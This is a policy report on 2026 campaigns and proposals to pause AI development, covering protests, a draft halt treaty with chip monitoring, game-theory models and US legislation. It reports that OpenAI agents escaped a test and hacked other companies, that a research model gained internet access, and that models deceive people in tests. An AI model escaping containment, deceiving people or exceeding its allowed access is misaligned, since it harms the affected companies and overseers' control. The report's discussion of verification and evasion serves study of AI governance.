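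Before asking people's opinion, YouGov told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity". This gave anyone without a firm opinion a reason to agree with them. Rethink Priorities let people answer that they were neutral, and about a fifth did.

In the two British results, three quarters of respondents supported the aim of preventing AI from exceeding human capabilities, but only 60% backed a ban to achieve it. The American result from October 2025 combines people who would wait for proof of safety with people who would never build superhuman AI, so it doesn't measure how many want a permanent ban.

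All these polls found more people for caution than against it, which is good evidence that caution is popular but weaker evidence that PauseAI's own policy is. The 69% supported six months of restraint on some projects, while PauseAI wants a worldwide pause that might never end. Gallup mentioned slower development as a drawback, but none of the questions asked people to accept more expensive services or a risk that China would move ahead.

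### The protests of 2026

Two people attended PauseAI's first British protest, outside DeepMind's London office in 2023. That October the group planned demonstrations in seven places across six countries, according to *Tomorrow the largest AI Safety protest ever*. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people on a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), written by a volunteer, put the same crowd in the thousands. PauseAI's figure is more likely, because organisers seldom underestimate their own marches.

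Nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco in March, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026), and hundreds marched there in July, according to Hunter's *Photos* (2026). The March demonstrators wanted each company to promise to pause if all its leading rivals did. The London hunger strikers had made a similar demand.

In September, news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade brought PauseAI tens of thousands of sign-ups within days. The group's British director, Joseph Miller, said that "suddenly the message clicks", as quoted by Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. About 1,000 people attended its London rally on 21 November, according to Mills (2026) in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, though Anadolu Agency reported hundreds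 in *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*.

Few of the new supporters turn up on a working day. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported about two dozen protesters on a Thursday in September. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported that a national walkout on Tuesday 20 October reached 50 American cities and campuses but drew only about two dozen people outside OpenAI.

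### Disputes within the movement

Stop AI's members defend disruption by pointing to the attention it has won. PauseAI keeps to lawful protest, partly because it needs politicians who will meet its members. Research on climate protest gives some support to Stop AI's case for disruption. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 British people before and after Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway in 2022, and found that those most aware of the blockade grew more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. But Friends of the Earth was already well known, while someone who hears of a blockade at OpenAI may not know that moderate groups exist and may associate the whole cause with the blockade.

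Alliances raise a harder problem because the groups involved object to AI for different reasons. PauseAI's proposal includes a ban on training AI with copyrighted material, partly because it would slow progress. Pull the Plug, its partner in the February march, objects to stolen copyright, surveillance and environmental damage. Its invitation to a second march in December, in *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, does not mention extinction. According to Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a nurses' union, climate groups and AI safety campaigners all backed the October walkout. One placard outside OpenAI read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

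Maxime Fournes, who leads PauseAI's global organisation, told the February marchers that they disagreed about much but had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down". Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* called their differences both a challenge and an opportunity. The allies bring numbers that safety campaigners lack, but companies could satisfy many of them by paying writers or building data centres that use less water, and then train superintelligence anyway.

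Campaigners also disagree about safety researchers who work at AI companies. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, has argued that these researchers lend respectability to a race they claim to fear. In 2022, Scott Alexander doubted that breaking with the companies that employ them was worthwhile. A conditional pause partly avoids this dispute, since employees can support it without denouncing their employer.

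### What the campaigns have achieved

No government has adopted the pause these groups want, and no leading company has stopped training because of them. The Longterm Wiki lists no policy wins for PauseAI.

ControlAI has the clearest results. By March 2026, it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices (ControlAI, 2026). It claims credit for two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where Bourgon, Max Tegmark and ControlAI's own staff testified. It also advised on an amendment that would let the British government shut down data centres in an emergency, a limited version of MIRI's off switch. The British Parliament had not considered the amendment when *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* appeared.

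PauseAI's growth is harder to attribute to its protests, because the surge in September 2026 followed news about AI agents. However, the group had already been organising for three years when these new supporters were looking for one to join.

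## Treaty designs for halting superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote one of the most detailed draft treaties, with fifteen articles and commentary. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people continued to use existing AI.

### The limits on training

The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use.

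| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Needs approval, approved methods and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 of further training on a model older than the treaty | Forbidden |

The upper limit is below the 3 × 10^24 operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues set it low because training methods keep improving and nobody can predict what a new model will be able to do. Other drafts are much looser. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared four drafts in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that their outright bans began anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* is at the upper end, so it would require a licence for Grok 4, the largest known training run, but would not ban it.

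Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to attend every medium-sized training run and approve it in writing, so either government could block such a run in any member country, including its rival.

### Registering and watching chips

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be kept in a declared building that inspectors could enter. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Each country would submit a register of its chips within 120 days, update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction. Factories could keep making AI chips only if inspectors could track each chip to its destination.

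In the declared buildings, inspectors would check that chips were running existing models and not training new ones. Chips exchange much more data during training, so slow cables between them would make large training runs impractical. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

This part of the draft is already dated. In August 2025 its authors thought that existing models could not obviously do much to advance AI research by themselves. Models now do a growing share of that research, so inspectors would also have to monitor what running models were working on, which the authors had warned would require more invasive checks.

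### Inspections, refusal and withdrawal

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the coalition by consensus. Members could ask it to order a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But because the council's decisions must be unanimous, either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Bernard Baruch had insisted in 1946 that no great power should have such a veto. Each country would still have its own spies, and blocking an inspection would look suspicious, but the draft is weakest against secret sites in the United States and China, the two countries most able to build them.

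Whistleblowers could report anonymously, and members would offer them and their families asylum. Employers could not enforce secrecy agreements against them.

Countries that refused to join would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment. If they pursued superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb their AI hardware. Members would promise not to retaliate against a justified attack, but this promise would not bind countries outside the treaty. Readers found the same problem in Yudkowsky's 2023 call for airstrikes. A single member could attack on its own judgement, and the council would review the decision only afterwards.

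A member could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment before leaving. It could still face attack afterwards. These terms were meant to avoid a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, after which it tested a bomb.

### Starting and ending the halt

Scher and colleagues concede that governments would not sign this treaty today and outline a gradual path to it. The United States and China would first promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on essential services. Later they would exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems, warn each other of large training runs and test inspection methods. They would negotiate limits only after these steps.

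The treaty has no end date. Its authors suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years and broadly agree that their methods work. Governments would also need the ability to prevent misuse and a cautious AI project already set up under global monitoring. Since the council amends the treaty by consensus, either the United States or China could prolong the halt even if the other had decided it was safe to resume.

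The authors admit that people would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would lose its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Inspections might expose secrets, and governments might abuse their new powers. The authors accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable.

### What inspectors can already do

| Method | What it checks | Readiness |
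|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from factory to data centre | New chips | Feasible, because few firms make the key parts |
| Visiting declared sites | Which chips are there | Ready, but labour-intensive |
| Timing a chip's replies to known servers | The chip's rough location | New |
| Satellite images and power records | Large undeclared sites | Satellites work down to about 10,000 H100s |
| Network taps, power sensors and security features in chips | What chips are computing | Needs research |
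| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Any violation | Ready, with uncertain results |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now. The most demanding audits, which include short-notice visits and taking sample chips apart, are not yet feasible.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classifies signal timing as a novel method that does not intrude on the owner. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within ten milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres from the server.

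It is much harder to confirm what chips are computing without exposing commercial or military secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching recording devices to the cables between chips, after both sides have examined the devices. The owner declares what the chips did, and a small computer cluster guarded by both sides repeats parts of the work, as in Shavit's scheme. Inspectors would learn whether the declaration was true without seeing the model. Power meters offer another check. If a site's electricity use implies 10^25 operations in a month but the declared jobs add up to only 6 × 10^24, inspectors would know to look for the rest.

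Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible solution to every implementation problem they identified, but engineers have not yet built or stress-tested many of the devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes first monitoring the traffic between a whole cluster and the outside world, which is easier than monitoring each chip. Its method would produce raw evidence that inspectors would still have to analyse. The MIRI authors expected secure monitoring inside the chips themselves to take another two to five years.

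Waiting for better tools has a drawback, however. Scher and Thiergart (2025) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that it may be very difficult to build monitoring that can withstand an adversary with highly capable AI.

### Secret projects

Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping track of chips because searching for hidden data centres looks difficult. The table below combines the MIRI draft's estimates of how fast a site could break the training limit with Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates of how visible the site would be.

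| H100s at the site | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Visibility if nobody disguises it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy to see |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Cooling equipment resembles a hospital's |
| 100 | 4 months | Fits in a 12-metre container |

Joshua Clymer wrote software to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre in his sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller ones. If a government disguised its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Analysts have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. Many of the others are probably traceable too, but about a million may not be.

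The draft's low training limit gives some protection against small hidden sites. A violator with 1,000 H100s could break the limit in 12 days but would need about three years for a run of 10^26 operations. With 10,000 H100s, that run would take about four months. A large state could therefore cheat significantly, and inspectors might depend on someone inside the project to expose it. A defector exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme only after it had run for years.

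### Research limits and falling thresholds

This protection shrinks as training methods improve, so the MIRI draft also restricts research. Members would ban work that made general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, let developers train models across scattered sites, or improved AI chips, though some of this research could continue under supervision.

An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s can perform about 5 × 10^23 operations in a year. If training a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations today, methods must become 200 times more efficient before such a cluster could train one in a year. At the threefold annual improvement that the MIRI draft cites, this would take about five years without restrictions on research. In a follow-up to the draft, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) guesses that a criminal ban would cut research effort to 1–10% of its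 former level. If the ban slowed progress to a tenth of its former pace, the five years would become about 50.

Scher calls this guess speculative, and it could be much too optimistic because AI models could do the forbidden research and a single discovery can equal years of ordinary progress. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed for a given capability about sevenfold.

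Researchers also need surprisingly few chips. About half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, too few for the treaty to require registration. Scher lists 28 ways to enforce the limits, including AI reviews of company code, interviews and sting operations, but considers secret data centres the hardest problem. One of his more promising ideas is to stop monitored clusters from using any new training method, so that anyone who made a discovery in secret could apply it only on unmonitored chips.

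The MIRI draft would place a heavy burden on free inquiry. Members could not allow anyone to teach, publish or fund prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue, but a better way to train a medical model may also improve a general one. In an emergency, the coalition's technical staff could widen the ban for 30 days without the council's approval. The United States has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret by default since 1946, and its courts have never settled whether this violates the right to free speech. The MIRI paper calls restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and defends it only as a necessity.

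### Abuse of the inspectors' powers

Scher's other methods include monitoring software on researchers' computers and secure workplaces where they could not bring their own devices. He acknowledges that officials could use such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Baker and colleagues would reduce the danger by monitoring only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Monitoring only such large projects is hard to reconcile with a treaty that registers groups of 17 chips.

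The MIRI authors reply that the current race is more likely than the treaty to lead to tyranny, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people could control a superintelligence. But governments would gain the new powers as soon as the treaty took effect, and the draft includes no independent court to restrain the two countries that run the council.

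### When a halt serves each state

Even a treaty that inspectors could enforce needs governments willing to join. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* quotes US Vice President JD Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and said he did not know, because China might not pause.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) examines when a selfish state would choose to pause. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. The paper models two states that each choose to race or pause. Racing increases a state's chance of building superintelligence first, but a state that wins by racing has a probability *r* of losing control of it, which the authors set at 15%. A state that pauses takes every precaution.

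Each side gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival does, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. If either side loses control, both get −*C*. In Armstrong and colleagues' earlier model, a disaster was no worse than total defeat by an enemy, but here it can be much worse.

Let *L* be a state's chance of losing when both sides choose the same policy, and let σ measure how unpredictable the winner is. If the rival pauses, a state does better to pause too when

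*C* ≥ (*W*/*r*)(1 − e^(−*r*/σ))*L* − 1.

If the rival races, the state does better to pause only when

*C* ≥ ((1 − *r*)*W*/*r*)(e^(*r*/σ) − 1)*L* − 1.

In each case, the state weighs a better chance of winning *W* against the risk that its own victory becomes a disaster. For two equally capable states, *L* is one half and the formulas give these thresholds.

| Risk *r* | Winner's advantage *W* | σ | *C* at which both can stably pause | *C* at which pausing is best whatever the rival does |
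|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 15% | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 15% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 21.3 |

In the first row, both states race if *C* is below 1.6 and pause if it is above 8.9, a level at which the gap between defeat and catastrophe is about nine times the gap between victory and defeat. Between those values, each state does best by copying the other, as in Grace's game at moderate levels of risk. A treaty with inspectors could then give each side the confidence to pause.

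A smaller prize for winning makes pausing easier in both cases. A higher risk of losing control has a mixed effect because, in the model, a state that takes more risk also moves faster. When the risk is higher, both sides can agree to pause at a lower *C*, but a state has more to lose by pausing alone.

Suppose one side has a large lead and would win 88% of the time if both chose the same policy, with the other values as in the first row. When *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Above that range, both pause without needing to trust each other.

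The model's "pause", however, is slow and careful development rather than a halt. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, and that superintelligence is always safe, so the model assumes that enough care removes all the danger. It also leaves out secret cheating. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that each side moves only once and that adding more states would probably make a moratorium harder to sustain.

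They argue that governments increasingly see losing control as costly, citing open letters, polls and the founding of AI safety institutes. The institutes test models but do not limit training, so they are weak evidence that any government puts *C* high enough to stop.

### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to restrain one another through threats. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country sought dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly corrupting its training runs or, at the extreme, attacking its data centres. They would have reason to do so whether they expected the project to succeed or to escape control, since either outcome could destroy them.

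Hendrycks and his coauthors think the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. Countries would still develop AI and compete under this arrangement.

This plan is easier to start than a treaty because rivals do not have to agree on a limit. But without one, a government might mistake an ordinary commercial training run for a bid for dominance, or fail to notice a gradual bid. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) expect deterrence to slow AI but not to halt it permanently. They also warn that if developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

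The MIRI treaty relies on similar threats against countries that refuse to join, and much of what treaty inspectors would provide is the openness Hendrycks and colleagues want. Both plans depend on finding dangerous projects in time. Deterrence may make that harder, because a government that expects attacks on its visible data centres has a strong reason to build hidden ones.

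## Company leaders and legislators call for slower development, 2026

Treaties require willing governments, and until 2026 most of the pressure on governments to restrain AI came from campaigners. The heads of AI companies said only that they might slow down if everybody else did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, collects some examples. Elon Musk said in December 2025 that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. In January, Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, which is close to what the London hunger strikers had asked of him. In February, Dario Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same.

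### The employees' letter and OpenAI's halts

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A week later, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, among them Amodei and staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta. They saw a real risk that AI would soon improve too fast for anyone to understand or control. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), they wanted the US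 government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. MIRI's "off switch" is also based on the idea of building such tools before they are needed.

OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces OpenAI's statement that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". The signatories of the March 2023 pause letter thought that point had already come.

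On 18 August, OpenAI announced another pause, this time a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning, Axios reported. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI reported in "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026) that it now runs frontier training without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

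These halts were temporary stops to fix problems. OpenAI resumed once it had better containment, without waiting for any advance in alignment. Although no company has tried stopping for six months, the halts show that a leading company can stop for eleven days while its rivals continue and still remain competitive. In November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis still ranked OpenAI's newest model second in the world.

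### Sanders's demand for a pause

In August Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. He asked them to pause AI development and quoted their own safety pledges (Stanciuc, 2026, *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*). On 3 September his *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders, 2026) called for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Sanders argued that if company leaders admit they are losing control of a technology, society should not let them make it more powerful.

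Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, released their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, on 23 September. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

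The first definition is much broader than the usual one, because an AI that only equals people would qualify. A prosecutor could argue that models on sale now already qualify, since they match skilled professionals at programming, mathematics and much else. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the ban extends to "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans. Researchers have observed existing models deceiving people in tests. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, but whoever enforced it would have to decide which systems it covered.

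*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill's penalties include up to 20 years in prison in some cases. Several employees of AI companies supported the bill under their own names. One, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games.

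### Amodei's plan for pacing

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). His second was that July's incident made him fear that a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He added that less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

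Amodei still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. He compared studying them for alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he wrote, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and he believed that gaining even a year or two by slowing down could greatly reduce the danger. Nora Belrose had made much the same objection to a pause in 2023, and Amodei's essay illustrates how better models have weakened it.

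Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This would need government support because some coordination between competitors raises legal problems. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed the call to slow down.

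On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published a more detailed proposal for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Under his proposal, companies would instead assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

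He also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the period.

| | Amodei's November plan | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A significantly more capable model, or a finding of unacceptable risk | The bill becoming law |
| What stops | Use of the new model to improve its successors, plus anything the government blocks | Development of advanced AI, and of superintelligence |
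| Duration | Perhaps 60 to 90 days for each model at first | Until a regulator has rules and reviews in place, but permanently for superintelligence |
| Enforcer | A qualified federal agency | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| China | Keep export controls and seek safety coordination | Pause at home without waiting, and seek a worldwide ban |

The permanent ban on superintelligence is the more drastic part of Sanders's bill. The temporary pause would end when officials had written rules and set up a review process, whether or not anyone had learned how to align AI. An administration that disliked the law could end the pause quickly by writing weak rules, or prolong it by failing to set up the department.

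### How much time a waiting period gains

A company can continue its research with its previous model during a waiting period. Suppose a new model lets researchers work *k* times as fast as the old one. In a wait of *w* days, they do with the old model what would have taken *w*/*k* days with the new one. The wait therefore delays research by *w*(1 − 1/*k*) days per generation, as long as the next model takes longer than *w* days to develop. If each generation makes research 50% faster, a 75-day wait delays research by 25 days per generation, and a 14-day wait delays it by less than five.

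Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, used a fuller model. He assumed the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every improvement in an AI model. In his median estimate, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates are very uncertain, but they fall well short of the year or two Amodei had hoped to gain. To gain that much time, the agency would have to lengthen the wait considerably, or the government would have to use its power to block training.

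Lifland welcomed waiting periods but thought limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research would work better than blocking models at set levels of capability. He also supported giving the government power to block models, but warned that each decision would be a contested judgement because the science of risk assessment is so poor. He disagreed more deeply with Amodei about how long it would take to make AI safe. Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Lifland thought that would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

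Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested another way to decide when to wait. As Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training. The company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. Companies can measure loss, so it leaves less room for argument than a judgement about danger. But it does not reflect what a model learns through reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within the limit and still produce a far more capable model. Kaplan supported shared measures but said a full system would have to compensate for such gaps.

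### The response in Washington

President Trump's position changed several times. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. The following week he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that technology executives were urging the UN to act at about the same time.

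On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Reuters reported that in early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His administration had meanwhile issued an accord on superintelligence that, according to Amodei, encouraged steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

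Trump became more willing to discuss the danger, but he still insisted that the United States remain ahead. That requirement rules out Sanders's pause but leaves some room for Amodei's plan, which Amodei presented as feasible because of the American lead.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that a company wants rules that protect it from competitors. Terry (2026) reported an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

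Congress has passed none of this. Besides Sanders's bill, Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) describes three major proposals for regulating frontier AI. All three would set up evaluations and create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main features |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations and the power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards |
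| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a law that would slow AI development, and it has one Republican backer. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is too slow if Amodei is right that disaster could be possible within a year.

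Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the prospects for regulation to change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Trump could still veto a bill, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him. Democrats also disagree about what to pass. Representative Ro Khanna responded to Sanders's bill by calling for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

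### China and the Paris Call

China set out its official position in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. China wants AI to remain under human control and supports international rules, but it insists that every country has an equal right to develop AI and objects to countries using technological monopolies to obstruct others. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. The 2023 initiative sets no limit on training, so China's support for human control does not amount to support for a halt.

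This position complicates Amodei's plan, because he wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States maintains export controls, which are exactly the kind of obstruction China objects to. He thinks the two are compatible and praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, after President Xi Jinping's state visit in September. A hotline can work between rivals that do not trust each other, but an agreement to slow down would require China to accept limits on its best models while it was still short of the chips it needed to catch up.

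Sanders compared the problem to nuclear arms control, noting that even Ronald Reagan had negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. Casar acknowledged an objection from the industry and others that the United States should not have to pause before reaching such a deal. Their bill would still have the United States pause first, and it has no provision for ending the pause if China refused to follow. Lifland also proposed an American pause, but he would resume development if negotiations failed.

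Some governments have agreed on milder measures. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, they promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so even a strict version would have left out most of the major countries and companies.

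### Moratoria on data centres

The most successful campaign to restrict the industry in 2026 targeted data centres. In November, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting their development, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). Several state and local authorities have also temporarily paused projects or approvals. In a Gallup poll, 70% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own area.

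Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a federal version earlier in the year. Their bill, described in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, would impose a moratorium on new data centres until Congress passed laws to limit their environmental damage, keep down electricity bills, prevent job losses and share the wealth from AI. It would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without such protections, including China. Congress has not passed the bill.

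These measures would slow AI only indirectly. A ban on construction leaves existing data centres running, and companies already own millions of chips, far more than one frontier training run needs. A long nationwide moratorium would restrict later growth, but a local one may only move construction to another county. The conditions for lifting the federal moratorium are also unrelated to control of AI.

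Still, data centre opponents have voters with a reason to care about a particular building, which advocates of a pause lack. Sanders has tried to join the two causes. On 1 December he told the Senate that the ballot results were "an unmistakable message" and called AI a "national emergency".

### Sincerity and self-interest

Amodei asked for a slowdown at a convenient time for Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was ahead of its competitors, had just become profitable and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading company has the least to lose from a rule that slows everybody. Karpf agreed that competition made AI more dangerous but asked why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

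Critics have also objected to Anthropic's own conduct. In February it dropped its promise of a unilateral pause, and on 18 November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signatories, who included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and some people who favour faster AI progress, objected that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also criticised its strategy of leading the industry to shame or entice others into adopting good safety practices. Amodei concedes that leading also speeds up the field, and that a company in second place can still set an example. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he thinks that spreading them doesn't justify the extra speed.

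On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, less than a quarter of the minimum wait Amodei wants the law to require. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how short this was. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now thought slowing to 85 was a more accurate comparison. Lifland was less critical and thought the practice was useful. He estimated that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up.

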